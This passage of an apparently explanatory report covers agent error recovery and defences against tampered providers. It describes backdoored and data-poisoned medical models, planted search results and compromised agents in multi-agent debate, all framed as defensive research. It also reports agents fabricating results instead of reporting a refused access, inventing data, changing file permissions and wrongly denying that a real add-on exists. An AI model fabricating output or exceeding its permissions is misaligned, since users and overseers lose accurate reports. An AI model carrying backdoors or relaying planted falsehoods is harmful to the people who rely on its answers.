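All these results depend on someone, or some program, deciding what counts as an error. Kaynar and colleagues first had two language models sort 216 runs into categories of behavior, such as getting stuck in a loop or drifting off the task. The models chose the same category for 67% of the runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

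Kappa was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When the same two models instead compared the final answers with the known truth, they agreed on 94% of the runs, and kappa was 0.91. This is a good reason to build tests around questions with known answers.

However, high agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. Both graders and the model that produced the published labels were Claude models, so they may share mistakes.

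The shopping study compared its automated grader with three human annotators on 100 runs. The grader's verdict on whether the agent had succeeded matched the annotators' majority in 76 of them, with a kappa of only 0.318. The grader was stricter, accepting 69 answers to the annotators' 89. The published success rates may therefore be too low, but comparisons between conditions are safer because the same grader judged them all.

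### Call the provider again or use another source

When a check finds a problem, the best next step depends on the fault. The table summarizes the short guide that the monitor's supervisor follows.

| Fault | First step | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, network error, locked database | Retry once or twice | Use another source or report the failure |
| Refused permission or login | Use another source; don't retry | Report the failure |
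| File or record not found | Look up the correct name | Report the failure |
| Malformed or partial data | Retry once | Treat the data as unavailable |

Agents often don't follow such a sequence unprompted. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that five of six open models retried a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. Adding a note that explained the error and the right next step raised success on one benchmark by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but had no measurable effect on a second benchmark.

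Retrying is risky when a tool call changes something. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that retried without checking the outside system often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking first significantly reduced these duplicates.

Calling the tool again doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Among shopping agents that had noticed a silent error, 65.5% of those that called the tool again completed the task, compared with 38.7% of those that didn't. Some agents got usable data and then didn't use it. One recovered the correct times of a video stream, then invented a ten-minute window and used that instead. So the answer needs another check after the agent recovers the data.

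When one source stays broken, an agent has to switch to another or stop. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this choice by making tools fail often in customer-service and similar tasks. A small Qwen model completed 64.3% of the retail tasks with working tools and 20.1% with failing ones. Its success rate rose to 36.9% when its prompt listed which tools could replace each other, how often runs had recovered from each error, and when to retry or give up. Most developers could write a simple version of that list.

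Repairing only the affected step may also be better than starting again. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a system with one recovery attempt succeeded in 94.0% of runs when it chose a repair to suit the fault, 88.2% when it made a whole new plan, and 85.3% when it only retried.

Some agents can repair the fault itself. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success on blocked files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. In a real system, though, someone may have blocked the file on purpose, so an agent shouldn't change its permissions without approval.

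### Withdraw the conclusions that depended on the error

Replacing a false item doesn't automatically correct what the model concluded from it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested agents that store conclusions for later use. When the researchers corrected a fact but didn't remove the outdated conclusion drawn from it, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 90.7%, because the agents kept finding that conclusion.

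Withdrawing a conclusion is also a mistake when other evidence still supports it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten open models a simple choice. Candidate B has priority and the highest score, so B wins. If B loses priority, B should still win on score. The models tended to drop the conclusion along with the evidence, choosing correctly in only 46.7% of such cases, compared with 93.1% when the loss of priority meant that another candidate should win.

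Brief written reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added an average of only 3.2 points across four kinds of task. It may be simpler to ask the question again in a new context with only the evidence that is still valid.

To find every affected conclusion, the system needs a record of what each conclusion was based on. *PACMI* (2026) recommends marking an outdated record as superseded instead of deleting it, because it may still correctly answer a question about the past. Its test provided annotated links between facts and conclusions, so it doesn't show how well a system could work out those links from ordinary text.

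### When cleaning the record makes things worse

Cheng and colleagues found that leaving a wrong draft in the context can make a model more likely to repeat the mistake, which suggests removing known errors. But a tool call, unlike a draft, may have changed something outside the context, such as a database or a calendar.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over after an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. Adding a note with the correct value beside the error raised the share of remaining items the models got right from 51% to 66%. Rewriting the record as if the agent had saved the correct value lowered that share from 50% to 44%, because the plan itself was still wrong and the record no longer showed this.

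In a second test, the researchers separately controlled whether a change to a database had happened and whether the record reported success.

| State of the database | Tasks completed, record reports failure (%) | Tasks completed, record reports success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The change did not happen | 45 | 28 |
| The change happened | 38 | 49 |

The models did best when the record was true. A false report of failure also caused duplicates. In tasks that added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row a second time in 51% of runs where the record falsely reported failure, compared with 4% where it correctly reported success.

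The note's advantage over the rewritten record in the first test may have several causes. The two differed in whether they were true, but the note also came from the user's side of the conversation and made clear that work remained.

Deleting a failed call can also do harm. Woo and colleagues tested errors that no retry could fix, where the model should stop and tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B did so 95% of the time with the original record, but only 2% of the time when they deleted the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's earlier message. When they kept the call and put the same note after it, the model stopped and told the user 100% of the time. These changes made little difference for most other models.

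A wrong draft is therefore fairly safe to delete, but the system should keep a record of an action until it has checked the action's effects and corrected them if necessary.

### Keep provenance and tell the user

A log of tool calls isn't enough to trace a claim, because it doesn't show which call supports which sentence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, finds that systems often log sources or tool calls but do little to connect them to individual claims.

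Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a tool that adds these connections. A reviewer can follow links from a claim in the final report back to the table behind it, the command that produced the table and any test of the result. The original messages and outputs come straight from the session, but a language model infers most of the links, so a reviewer should open the original output before relying on a link.

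A simpler system only needs to save each provider's name and version, the exact request, the raw reply and the time, and to number each reply so that later statements can cite it. With these records, a developer who learns that a database was wrong last week can find the answers that used it.

If the system can't repair the problem, it has to tell the user. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. The agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other 5. When it was given a note that explained the error and instructed it to inform the user, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented no results.

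General warnings help less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered questions with AI advice. A standing disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words made people rely less on wrong advice in some conditions, but generally didn't make them better at judging when to rely on the AI's advice. In another experiment the paper describes, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with source citations.

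*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations written by a model made people less likely to detect errors in data that an AI system had extracted from documents.

A warning should therefore state what is missing and let the user check it. For example, the clinical-trial assistant could write that the registry returned only 100 of 340 matching trials, and link to the full list.

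## Guard against a provider that supplies falsehoods on purpose

Someone who tampers with a provider can choose which questions it gets wrong, whereas accidental errors occur wherever the provider is weak. Feng and colleagues hoped the public would contribute specialist models to Knowledge Card, but they warned that someone could train a specialist on disinformation or propaganda and present it as a harmless source. Contributors would also write the short description used to select their specialist, so an attacker could use a misleading description to attract particular questions. Feng and colleagues suggest defensive research and the rules of model-sharing sites as protection, but they tested neither.

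An attacker can make a falsehood plausible, and the adoption tests showed that models repeat plausible falsehoods most readily. The attacker can also target a subject the receiver knows little about, such as a newly approved drug, and leave every other answer correct, so a test that doesn't cover that subject won't detect the problem.

### How a 99% accurate provider can do more harm than none

Suppose a medical assistant answers 10,000 questions, and 100 of them concern dangerous drug combinations. A wrong answer to one of those 100 does 1,000 units of harm, and any other wrong answer does 1 unit. The assistant is right 90% of the time on its own, but it copies whatever a provider returns.

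| Provider | Accuracy (%) | Wrong on the 100 dangerous questions | Wrong on the other 9,900 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 990 | 10,990 |
| Honest, with evenly spread errors | 97 | 3 | 297 | 3,297 |
| Tampered, with errors only on dangerous questions | 99 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |

The tampered provider is the most accurate of the three options, yet it does nine times as much harm as having no provider. It would pass the simple break-even formula because its 99% accuracy is well above the receiver's 90%. A more cautious receiver would reduce the harm, but not enough. If false outputs overrode only a fifth of the receiver's right answers on the dangerous questions, it would still get 28 of those questions wrong, causing 28,000 units of harm.

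A random test of 400 questions would include about four of the dangerous ones, and a tester who read the errors might notice what they had in common. If a narrower attack affected only one question in 10,000, a random test of 400 would have a 96% chance of missing every affected question. The test would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Directly testing the subjects where false answers would do the most harm takes far fewer questions, provided the tester can guess which subjects an attacker would choose.

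### Tampered specialist models

The clearest measurements come from medical models. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on patient notes with either sound or harmful answers. The table compares two copies trained to recommend drugs. The first row shows how often they recommended a dangerous drug combination, and the other rows show their accuracy on standard medical exams and question sets.

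| Measure | Sound training (%) | Harmful training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5 | 60.2 |
| MedQA | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| MedMCQA | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| PubMedQA | 67.7 | 61.2 |

The drop on PubMedQA is probably too large to be due to chance, but someone with only the tampered copy would have no reason to suspect a drop. Another copy, trained on accurate answers about diagnostic tests, scored 61.6% on the same questions.

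Tampering with a small part of a model or its training data can be enough to make the model supply falsehoods. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, with no effect on other tasks. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on the usual benchmarks. The increase in harmful answers was modest, however, at 4.8% according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

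A direct test would probably reveal the drug model's fault. Because the fault appears 60% of the time, a test on five patient notes would have only a 1% chance of missing it. A *backdoor* is harder to find, because it changes a model's output only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a phrase or a person's name. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors. Some gave negative answers about one public figure and otherwise behaved normally. In the most effective version at each of six model sizes, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed this person were negative, compared with at most 3% of answers on other subjects.

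Average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of clean models' accuracy. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10%, but they rose in the models that slanted their answers, so a tester looking for a decline would have missed the change. Recognizing the shift also requires a clean version of the model for comparison, which an outside buyer seldom has.

Hughes and colleagues searched for trigger words by trying about 24,000 candidates, and the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. They had put the real trigger on the list themselves, so a search by someone who didn't know it would probably do worse. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) criticizes earlier detectors for looking mostly for narrow, explicit triggers and not generalizing well to misinformation.

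Defenses also become less effective once attackers know the method. Yang, Jin and colleagues found that rewording each request before it reached the tampered GPT-4o lowered the attack's success by an average of 42.65%. When they included reworded requests in the harmful training, the reduction was only 10.46%. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) inspected the weights of two small models and identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but the method failed on models trained to evade it.

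### Poisoned documents and search results

An attacker doesn't need access to a model if the receiver reads the open web. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built collections of articles about invented events and put one false article at the top of the results of an agent's first search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although true articles remained available and the agent could keep searching. It made 6.6 tool calls per question, compared with 6.5 without the false article. The tested models stayed confident when they were wrong. Accuracy among people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%, but the sample was small.

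This loss is much larger than in the earlier tests where agents usually recovered from one bad result. The likely reasons are that the false article was written to mislead on that exact question, and that the events were invented, so the models had no prior knowledge of them to use instead. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Results for newer models vary widely. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on search results with planted material promoting a product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the product or service, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases. One kind of attack succeeded against Gemini 39% of the time with one false source, 55% with two and 77% with three, but repeating a single source made little difference.

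Removing duplicates is worthwhile for other reasons, but it won't stop an attacker who publishes different pages under several names. The system has to check whether the sources are independent, for example by looking for shared ownership or a common original. Chen, Ren and colleagues recommend such checks along with provenance records, but they tested only simpler defenses. A warning in the prompt lowered the attacks' success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

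A model can also be too resistant and reject true information. Asked ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real assistant program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied eight times that the program or a suitable add-on existed, even though nobody had tampered with the search results. When the results included planted pages, GPT-5.4 mini recommended an invented add-on all ten times. A test of resistance therefore needs genuine but unfamiliar sources as well as false ones.

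Filters can remove some poisoned documents before the receiver reads them. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for documents that affect a second model's internal activity differently from the rest. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if most of the retrieved documents are honest and the attacker can't access the second model. Making the receiver itself more resistant also works less well when poisoned passages dominate the results, according to *RAGuard* (2026), which instead trains the retrieval model to rank those passages lower. It may be easy for an attacker to supply most of the results on an obscure subject with few honest pages.

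### One compromised agent in a group

A group of agents can outvote one false answer, but discussion may give that answer more influence. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had read a false passage but had not been told to deceive. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. When one of three agents had read it, debate was no more accurate than a majority vote among three separate answers, and on moral questions debate was 7 to 12 points less accurate.

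The misinformed agent's answer spread because that agent disagreed with the others more often, not because it was unusually persuasive. Other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. A developer can therefore limit the damage by changing who speaks last, or by taking a vote before any discussion. But debate often did better than the vote when at least two of the three agents had read the false passage.

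Adding an agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised it by up to 18 points when every agent had read the false passage, and did not measurably lower it when the passage was true. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged misleading, so ordinary errors would probably do less harm.

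An agent instructed to deceive may do more damage, since it can adapt its arguments to the discussion. *TAMAS* (2025) points out that a single compromised agent can mislead the whole group, and that nonsense is easier to detect than persuasive falsehoods. In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), agents that hid their intentions disrupted groups with a central coordinator, groups without one, and layered groups, to different degrees.

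One defense is to score how trustworthy each message is. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) reports that this remained effective on physics questions even when three of four agents were compromised, a situation in which a majority vote would be useless. But an attacker who knows how the scoring works could write messages to pass it.

### Known origins, limited powers and quick withdrawal

The first precaution is to know who made a provider and to use one exact version of it. A publisher can add a digital signature to a model file, which lets anyone confirm that the file came from that publisher and that nobody has changed it since. This stops a third party from swapping in an altered copy. It doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest or trained the model on poisoned data without noticing, because authenticating a model's source does not establish how the model behaves (*Weight-Space Backdoors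 in Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026).

That paper also tested a scanner for altered weights. The scanner labeled four of five tampered models "backdoored", but it labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A buyer would have good reason to reject a model labeled "backdoored" but would learn almost nothing from the label "suspicious". Yang, Jin and colleagues sensibly advise using specialist models only from trusted sources, but their experiments didn't measure how much protection this gives.

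Limiting what one provider can decide helps even if every test misses the tampering. In the clinical-trial assistant, the small medical model could supply background, but a claim that two drugs are safe together would have to match a separate drug reference. It's also safer to keep a provider from writing to memory that other agents use. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) explains that shared memory and the connections between agents affect how far a compromise spreads and make the compromise much harder to undo.

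A company can change an online service without changing the service's name, whereas a signed file stays the same until someone replaces it. Testers should therefore repeat their tests of a service after every announced update and also at random times. Keeping some questions secret and mixing them into normal traffic makes the tests harder for the supplier to recognize. Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, which gradually increases a system's exposure to possible harm. Their guide assumes that one organization controls all the agents, and it excludes adversarial scenarios. Good results in the early stages are weaker evidence here because an attacker could arrange for the false answers to start later.

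Withdrawing a provider quickly limits the harm once someone finds a problem. If the tampered provider in the table handled its 10,000 questions over a month, switching it off after one day would leave about three false answers on dangerous questions instead of 100. This is only practical if the developer has a switch for each provider, a tested replacement and a record of which answers used which version. The developer also needs to withdraw any conclusions that agents saved from the provider.

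### Which earlier checks still work

| Check | Value against deliberate falsehood | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Mostly lost | The errors can fall outside the test |
| Tests on high-stakes subjects | Partly kept | They can find a fault across a whole subject, but not one with an unknown trigger |
| Provider's confidence score | Lost | The attacker can control the score as well |
| Agreement across repeated samples | Mostly lost | A tampered model can give the same false answer every time |
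| Relevance filter | Lost | The attacker can write text that fits the question |
| Comparison with other sources | Kept while most are honest and independent | The attacker has to create or control many sources |
| Comparison with trusted evidence | Kept | The attacker would also have to alter the evidence |
| Exact recalculation | Kept if the inputs come from elsewhere | The result doesn't depend on the provider |
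| Provenance records | Kept | They show which answers need correcting |

The screen that Alber and colleagues built compares a model's statements with trusted evidence, in this case a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About a fifth of the items it flagged were harmless, so a person or a second check would have to review the flagged items. Such a screen can only help with relationships in its database, so it offers less protection against falsehoods about new drugs.

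Asking the receiver to review its own answer is a poor substitute. On consumer technology questions where an attack had succeeded, Chen, Ren and colleagues had the models rate the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.61, while a separate model that didn't know about the attack rated the same answers 0.30.

The adoption test described earlier is still useful because it measures how often the receiver adopts errors, whatever their source. To guard against deliberate falsehoods, the tester should plan around the adoption rate for the most persuasive false items, not the average rate.
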